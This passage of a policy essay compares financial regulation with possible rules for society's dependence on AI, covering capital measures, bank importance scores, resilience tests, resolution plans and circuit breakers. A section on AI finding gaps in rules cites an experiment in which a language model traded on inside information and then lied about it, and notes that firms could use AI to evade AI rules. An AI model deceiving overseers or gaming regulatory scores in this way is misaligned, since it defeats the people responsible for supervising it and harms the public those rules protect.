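Disagreement between risk models is a harder objection to answer. *Model Risk of Risk Models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2016) compared common methods of forecasting market and systemic risk. The methods gave similar results in calm periods but diverged in turbulent ones, when a regulator most needs to choose between them.

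Regulators don't always follow the evidence from a crisis, even when it is good. The international minimum leverage ratio for banks is 3 percent. Haldane and Madouros calculate that the world's largest banks would have needed a ratio above 7 percent to be safe in the financial crisis, and that about 4 percent would have given the best balance between missed failures and false alarms.

Finance's remaining advantage is knowledge of causes. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that the same weaknesses lie behind every crisis: high leverage, a rush for cash when markets fall, and too little knowledge of who is in trouble. Regulators can limit leverage without knowing what will set off the next crisis. AI regulators have only a theory of how dependence leads to a loss of influence, and no case in which the whole process has occurred.

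A regulator can narrow the data gap between AI and finance for small failures, such as an office that cannot cope with an outage, by collecting cases. This would not work for a permanent loss of influence across a society, because the first case would come too late to calibrate anything. Financial databases exist because countries recovered from their crises and economists could study those crises afterwards.

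### Rescues improvised in 2008

Bagehot wanted central banks to announce in advance whom they would help. In 2008 much of the panic was among firms without regular access to central bank loans, and American officials improvised the rules. After Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March, the Federal Reserve opened a lending programme for investment banks under an emergency power it had last used to lend in the 1930s. In September the Treasury guaranteed money market funds, and in October the Federal Reserve began buying companies' short-term debt directly.

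Investors had little chance of predicting which firms officials would rescue. Within six months, officials saved the investment bank Bear Stearns, let the larger Lehman Brothers fail and, a day later, rescued the insurer AIG. They said afterwards that they could not legally lend to Lehman because it lacked enough good collateral, a claim economists still dispute. Bagehot's distinction between sound and unsound borrowers was little help, because the country's leading bankers could not agree on whether Lehman was solvent.

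So the backstop was less dependable than the doctrine suggests, but officials could extend it quickly to new borrowers and reuse the programmes they had designed. Congress later restricted emergency lending to programmes open to a broad group of firms, and when markets seized up in March 2020, the Federal Reserve revived several of the 2008 programmes within days.

An AI regulator could draw up the paperwork for a rescue as quickly as a financial regulator, but it could not produce trained clerks as quickly. Better data would not change this, so except in the case of outages, the gap between finance and AI is a difference in kind rather than degree.

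### AI that looks for gaps in the rules

Finance may also lose some of its advantages. Lehman needed accountants and lawyers to find and use the exception behind Repo 105. Danielsson and Uthemann, writing for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), warn that AI is very good at this kind of search. A bank could ask it for trades with the same economic result and a lower capital charge, or for a way to classify loans that minimizes required capital. It might find many of these before a supervisor noticed the first.

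Supervisors face what has been called the defender's dilemma, because an attacker needs only one gap while a defender has to guard them all. If a rulebook has 1,000 possible gaps and supervisors have a 99.9 percent chance of closing each one, the chance that at least one stays open is still 63 percent. An open gap mattered little when a team of lawyers needed several months to find it.

The usual deterrents may also work less well when banks use AI. Fines and lost bonuses affect bankers, but a bank may be unable to explain what its AI system did or say who was responsible. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which a language model instructed to obey securities law traded on inside information and lied about it.

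Supervisors can also use AI. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest connecting a supervisor's system directly to the banks' systems to test how those systems would respond to a shock or a new rule. But in *AI and Systemic Risk*, Danielsson (2024) suspects that AI will help those who evade control more than those who enforce it. Banks have more money than their supervisors, and finding one gap in the controls takes less computing than finding all of them.

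Regulated companies, including the developers of the strongest models, would be able to use AI to look for ways around AI rules from the day the rules took effect. A lab could ask its own model for the easiest way to get a better score. A new regulatory measure for AI would therefore not get the decades that bank capital requirements had when only people were trying to get around them.

### Whether an invented unit could be repaired

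The history of bank capital can support either side. One reading is that the unit has failed repeatedly, so flaws in the units proposed for AI should not deter regulators. The other is that regulators were able to repair it each time. They added a leverage ratio and an output floor, and in 2011 the American accounting standard-setter removed the test that Repo 105 relied on.

Regulators could make these repairs because a bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital. This did not prevent Lehman's Repo 105 transactions, since its books balanced at every step. But it means that a loss must eventually appear in the accounts, and regulators can then compare it with the capital that the rule required. Under the 1988 accord, $100 of home mortgages counted as $50 of assets, so a bank needed $4 of capital against them, or 8% of $50. If those mortgages later lost $10, the requirement was $6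 too low.

Nothing similar would correct Effective Compute-at-Risk. If a model below the top tier caused a disaster, the regulator would learn that the threshold was too high or the score too low, but not whether the error came from the estimate of autonomy, the estimate of reach or the decision to multiply them. If no disaster happened, the regulator would learn even less, because it couldn't tell whether the score was accurate or it had just been lucky.

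However, people can find errors in a measure without an accounting identity. Scientists improved the thermometer by checking it against things like the melting point of ice. A measure can be corrected if some independent result shows how wrong it was. If an office reports that its staff could decide 1,000 claims a week without AI and they manage 400 during an outage, its estimate was 600 claims too high, and the regulator can look for the reason. Regulators could therefore correct measures of what an office can do, even though somebody had to invent them, but they would have no independent result against which to check a single index of society's dependence on AI.

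Correcting a flawed measure also takes time and requires someone with the power to do it. Basel's output floor will reach full strength in the European Union 17 years after the studies that showed the need for it, but governments have kept the power to change the rules in the meantime. If a measure failed to detect a permanent loss of human influence, there might be nobody left with the power to correct the mistake.

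## Financial rules that do not need a common unit

Regulators may not need a single index of society's dependence on AI, because several financial rules work without adding up risks in money. Some compare firms with one another, and others test whether a service would survive a disruption.

### The score for systemically important banks

Regulators ask for extra capital from the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, so they need a way to identify them. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2019) scores each bank in five equally weighted categories: size, links to other financial firms, how hard the bank would be to replace, complexity, and business abroad. Most categories combine two or three indicators, such as the payments a bank handles and the assets it holds for customers.

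All of these are amounts of money, but adding them would make little sense, because a euro that passes through a bank as a payment is very different from a euro it has lent. The Committee therefore converts each amount into a share of the total for a sample of large banks:

Indicator score = bank's amount ÷ total for the sample × 10,000

In the Committee's hypothetical example, a bank with 3 percent of the total scores 300. Each category score is the average of its indicator scores, and the final score is the average of the five category scores.

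| Category | Indicator scores | Average | Amount that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Links to other financial firms | 300, 125, 200 | 208.3 | 208.3 |
| Difficulty of replacement | 500, 2,000, 10 | 836.7 | 500 |
| Complexity | 375, 400, 400 | 391.7 | 391.7 |
| Business abroad | 75, 50 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

The last column averages 282.5, which rounds to 283. A bank that scores 130 or more counts as systemically important. At 283, this bank must hold extra capital equal to 1.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. The Committee capped the replacement category at 500 because it found that the category affected the results more than intended. Without the cap, this bank would score 350 and have to hold 2 percent. The November 2026 list contains 29 banks, according to Yicai's *2026年全球系统重要性银行名单出炉 我国五大银行分组保持不变* (2026).

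A government could score AI suppliers in a similar way, with categories such as hospitals, benefits offices and courts. It would compare each supplier's share of hospitals only with other suppliers' shares of hospitals, so it would not need to decide how many hospitals equal a court. It would still have to choose the categories and their weights. Suppliers would have to report their sales by type of customer, which they know much better than what those customers would lose without AI.

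Such a score could identify the suppliers that need the closest supervision, but it would not measure how dependent a country had become on AI, because shares always add up to 100 percent however much the sector grows. According to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, the sample's total exposures rose from €66.3 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112.3 trillion at the end of 2024. A bank with 3 percent of the total would have scored 300 for size in both years, although its exposures had grown from about €2.0 trillion to €3.4 trillion. Likewise, if every hospital and ministry doubled its reliance on AI without changing supplier, no supplier's score would change.

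American regulators also use a second score, which mostly compares banks with fixed totals from 2012 and 2013. Each score produces a surcharge, and banks must meet the larger one. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) reports that from the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the share-based scores of the eight American banks on the list fell by 3 percent overall, while their fixed-base scores rose by 18 percent. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, finds that six of these banks now face higher surcharges under the American rules than under the Basel method.

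The Federal Reserve thinks some of the rise in the fixed-base scores comes from economic growth rather than greater risk. It proposes dividing most of the score's coefficients by 1.2 and adjusting them each year for growth in nominal GDP. The Bank Policy Institute and Financial Services Forum (2026), which represent large banks, also argue that the old coefficients ignore a decade of growth.

An AI regulator should copy the fixed base, since it would show growing dependence on AI, but not the GDP adjustment, which could hide much of that growth. If dependence grew by 20 percent a year and AI pushed GDP growth up to 15 percent, the adjusted score would rise by only about 4 percent a year.

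### Impact tolerances

British banks and insurers must also prepare for disruptions unrelated to running out of money. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* (2022) requires each firm to identify the important services it provides to outsiders and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption the firm could accept. Every tolerance includes a time limit. For example, a bank might decide that its payments service must never be down for more than 24 hours. It can also add a measure of volume, such as a minimum percentage of normal capacity. Firms should set each tolerance at the point where further disruption would threaten the firm itself, its policyholders or financial stability.

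Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within these limits during a severe disruption, according to Mondaq's *6 weeks to the operational resilience deadline* (2025). Regulators expect a firm to tell them if it exceeds one, as JD Supra's *New operational resilience requirements and guidance for UK financial services firms* explains.

When firms set an impact tolerance, their limit on a disruption, the Prudential Regulation Authority tells them to assume that the disruption will happen and to ignore its cause and probability. Impact tolerances are attractive for AI because setting one does not require a record of past crises. A hospital could base its limit on how long patients can wait when its AI system fails, without knowing how often the system will fail.

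Impact tolerances work well for sudden failures. A firm has to stay within its limits even when a supplier causes the failure, so it has good reason to arrange a backup. But the backup can be another AI system. A hospital could meet its tolerances for decades even as the last pharmacists able to check a prescription without AI retire. A test would detect this loss of skill only if it were run without any AI.

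### Running a hospital pharmacy without AI

Hospitals already practise working on paper in case their electronic records fail, and a regulator could require similar practice for working without AI. Suppose an AI system checks a hospital's 1,200 routine prescriptions a day for wrong doses and dangerous combinations, and pharmacists approve the results. The regulator requires the pharmacy to work for three days without the system. During that time, the queue of unchecked prescriptions must never exceed 24 hours of work, and other staff handle urgent cases.

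If a pharmacist can check 120 prescriptions a day unaided, the result depends on how many are on duty.

| Pharmacists on duty | Prescriptions checked per day | Queue after three days | Hours needed to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 720 | 1,440 | 48 |
| 7 | 840 | 1,080 | 31 |
| 8 | 960 | 720 | 18 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |

The hospital needs eight pharmacists to pass the test. The test measures how much human capacity the hospital has kept, in prescriptions a day. Nobody has to convert that capacity into money or compare it with a benefits office's.

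Pharmacists could work much faster by approving everything, so the test also needs planted errors in prescriptions for invented patients. If the regulator plants 60 errors and the pharmacists catch 54, they have caught 90 percent, but with so few errors the true rate could easily be anywhere from 80 to 95 percent. One test would therefore miss a small decline in accuracy, though results from many hospitals or several years could reveal it.

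The hospital would have to protect patients during the test. It could keep the AI system running but hide its results from the pharmacists, and have a separate team compare those results with the pharmacists' own before any medicine left the pharmacy. It would also need a rule for stopping the test early. The Prudential Regulation Authority accepts that continuing a disrupted service can do more harm than suspending it, for instance when a firm cannot trust its data.

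Most of the cost would come from keeping enough staff. If the hospital would otherwise have six pharmacists on duty, and each of the two extra ones costs $600 a day, the requirement costs $1,200 a day, or $1 a prescription. The net cost is lower if the extra pharmacists do other useful work on ordinary days. But all eight need regular practice without AI, which takes time away from patients, and the test delays some medicines. Testing one ward at a time would reduce the delays, but staff from other wards could then help out, so the hospital would look better prepared for a full outage than it was.

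A hospital could also cheat in several ways besides borrowing staff:

- It could have AI check repeat prescriptions the day before the test.
- It could postpone planned operations so that fewer prescriptions arrived.
- It could keep eight pharmacists in practice for the test and let everyone else's skills fade.
- Pharmacists could consult a chatbot on their own phones.
- If the hospital chose which services to test, it could leave out those it could no longer run by hand.

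Surprise dates would make the first two harder, and inspectors could pick the pharmacists at random from the staff list. The regulator should also choose the services and write the scenario itself, because a hospital would be tempted to make its own scenario mild. In finance, firms write their own "severe but plausible" scenarios, and the Investment Association (2024), a trade body for fund managers, found that its members interpret the phrase differently.

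Repeated tests can detect slow drift if the requirement stays the same and the regulator sees the full results, not just whether the hospital passed. Suppose each pharmacist can check 120 prescriptions a day at the first test, 115 at the second and 110 at the third. With eight pharmacists, the queue after three days rises from 18 hours of work to 22 and then 26. The hospital fails only the third test, but the regulator could have seen the decline at the second.

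The test still covers only the services on the list. It would not show whether patients or voters could make the hospital change how it uses AI, which is closer to what gradual disempowerment is about.

### Critical suppliers and concentration limits

An outage at one large supplier could disrupt hundreds of firms that had each prepared for it separately, so financial regulators have begun to supervise some suppliers directly. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists the first four suppliers designated in Britain: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. They must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Tech Monitor. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) explains that the rules took effect in January 2025 but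 apply to a supplier only after the Treasury designates it. They therefore applied to no supplier for the first 18 months.

The EU has designated 19 suppliers under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, according to Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*. They include Bloomberg, IBM and the London Stock Exchange Group as well as cloud companies, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

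Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the British list, although a parliamentary committee had recommended designating both AI and cloud providers. Both regimes exist to protect finance, so a government that wanted to supervise a company because hospitals relied on it would need a new law.

Mendonca and Baily (2026) want to use duties like these as a proxy for capital. The most important AI suppliers would have to show that they have spare systems that take over when the main ones fail, and that customers could realistically switch to a competitor. Mendonca and Baily accept that no financial tool transfers directly to AI, and consider job losses a bigger problem than a financial crisis caused by AI.

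Their proposal would do one of capital's jobs, helping a system get through a shock, but only for certain shocks. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, point out that a dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss wherever the loss arises, whereas safeguards for AI are not interchangeable. For example, a hospital can't use spare review staff to undo a payment, and a second data centre helps after a fire but not if the fault is in the model that both centres run.

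Mendonca and Baily also suggest limiting how much a financial firm may rely on a single AI provider, much as regulators limit how much a bank may lend to one borrower. They cite an estimate that three companies supply about 88 percent of the business market for large language models. The limit for banks is a percentage of capital, but a limit for AI could be a share of a firm's tasks.

Whether this helps depends on what staff can do without AI. Suppose 50 hospitals use supplier A and another 50 use supplier B. If A fails, 50 hospitals lose all their AI, but if a rule makes every hospital divide its work equally between the two suppliers, all 100 lose half. The six pharmacists in the earlier example could handle half the prescriptions for as long as necessary, but not all the prescriptions, so the rule helps that hospital. If hospitals had only two pharmacists left, losing half their AI could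 stop the service, and the rule would spread the failure to more hospitals.

Concentration limits and supervision of suppliers do little about slow drift. A hospital that delegates everything to AI can comply with a concentration limit by using several suppliers. If supervision makes those suppliers more reliable, the hospital has even less reason to keep staff who can work without them.

### Resolution plans

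Large banks have to plan for their own failure. American regulators review these plans, often called living wills, and in April 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the country's eight systemically important banks. A plan for an AI company could list the customers for whom its models are vital, how much notice each would need, and who would run the models if the company closed. Pranav Mehta proposes similar plans for shutting down individual models.

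Authorities may not follow a failing bank's resolution plan. Credit Suisse had one in 2023, but the Swiss government arranged a sale to UBS instead. Switching AI suppliers may also take longer than moving bank accounts. Regulators can transfer a failed bank's deposits to another bank over a weekend, while a hospital could need months to test a different model.

Resolution plans are meant for sudden failure, but regular updates to them could also reveal gradual increases in dependence. Suppose an AI company's plan lists 40 public services that would need more than 90 days to switch away from its models, and three years later it lists 160. The regulator would know that dependence had deepened even though nothing had failed. To slow that growth, the regulator would have to attach a consequence to the number. For example, the Basel Committee mentions that national supervisors could demand more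 capital from systemically important banks that lack a credible plan.

### Exercises for the whole system

Firms' backup plans can each look sound and still fail when all the firms use them at once. Suppose ten hospitals would each be two pharmacists short in an AI outage, and each plans to hire two from the same agency, which has eight. Any one hospital could pass a test of its own plan, but an outage at all ten would require 20 pharmacists.

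Financial authorities look for such conflicts by running simulations with many firms. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) describes exercises with several rounds, in which firms learn what the others have done and respond. Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, wants authorities to assume that simultaneous disruption at many firms is more likely than they have assumed so far. She also asks whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions, as in a Ukrainian programme launched in 2022. Mendonca and Baily suggest scenarios for AI, such as the failure of a large cloud provider or a political crisis that cuts off the supply of chips.

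These exercises suit sudden failures better than gradual change. Officials could write a scenario in which dependence on AI grows for ten years, but the participants would be today's staff, most of whom learned their jobs before AI. The exercise would not show how successors who had never worked without AI would cope.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops trading when prices fall too fast. American stock exchanges pause for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, pause again at 13 percent, and close for the day at 20 percent. They paused four times in March 2020.

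Breeden raises the possibility of a similar market-wide stop or limit on trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. The idea is under study and is not yet a proposal. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations of what makes AI trading agents behave like a herd.

A circuit breaker would need a carefully chosen trigger. Giovanni Cespa and Thierry Foucault argue that breakers based on prices will not prevent a crash that spreads between kinds of assets, according to WatersTechnology's *Cass Questions Circuit Breakers in New Study*. They want additional "liquidity breakers".

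A benefits agency could also have a circuit breaker, which might suspend AI decisions if the share of claims refused doubled from one day to the next. But stopping the system is only useful if the service can wait or people can take over. Investors can wait 15 minutes for trading to resume, and most claimants could wait a day. Many patients could not, so a hospital needs enough trained staff to take over before it can safely use a circuit breaker.

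Breakers that compare each day with the one before cannot detect slow drift. If share prices fell by 1 percent every day, the American breakers would never trip, but after 60 trading days the market would have lost 45 percent. Similarly, refusals could rise a little each week until few people received benefits. The agency could detect this by comparing refusals with a fixed starting level, much as the second American score for banks uses a fixed base.

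### Whether only advance limits work

Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity, argue in a preliminary paper that only structural limits set in advance can remove the most serious shared risk from AI agents, which take actions themselves instead of advising people. They argue that monitoring these systems and intervening after they have started to go wrong cannot remove that risk.

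The first part of the argument is about shared models. Suppose 1,000 offices each have a 1 percent chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. On average, ten offices fail per year, whether or not the failures are connected. In the worst 1 percent of years, an average of about 19 offices fail if the failures are independent, but all 1,000 fail if they use the same model and its flaw affects them all together. Adding more offices makes independent failures more predictable as a share of the total, but does not reduce the risk of a shared failure.

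The second part is about harm that nobody can undo, such as a leak of private data. Nagaraj and Lee assume that such actions occur at random at a certain rate, which can be written as λ a year:

Chance of at least one such action in t years = 1 − e^(−λt)

If λ is 0.02, the chance over ten years is 18 percent. Removing half the agents' opportunities to take such actions would halve λ and cut the chance to about 10 percent. Under their assumptions, every policy of monitoring and intervention leaves the chance at 18 percent. They therefore want regulators to take the most dangerous powers away from agents and limit shared dependence on any single model before anything goes wrong.

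This conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions that review cannot intercept an irreversible action and that controls on a running system do not affect when such actions happen. Together, these almost immediately imply that monitoring is useless against irreversible harm. They are reasonable assumptions for an agent that can delete a database in a second, but not for a bank that holds every large payment for an hour, during which someone who understands the payment can cancel it. Nagaraj and Lee also stress that their numbers are illustrative and that nobody has yet estimated the real ones.

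They don't regard variety among models as a complete solution either. Agents may defer to one another more under stress, in which case they could all make the same mistake even if each ran on a different model.

The case against monitoring is weaker for a slow loss of human capacity. A pharmacy whose test results worsen each year still has trained pharmacists who can teach others, so the regulator has time to act. The case applies better to the last stage, when nobody remains who could reverse the loss. Limits on shared dependence would not prevent that stage. If a country divided its benefits offices equally among ten unrelated models, a flaw in one model would affect only a tenth of the offices, but AI could still be making every decision in all of them.
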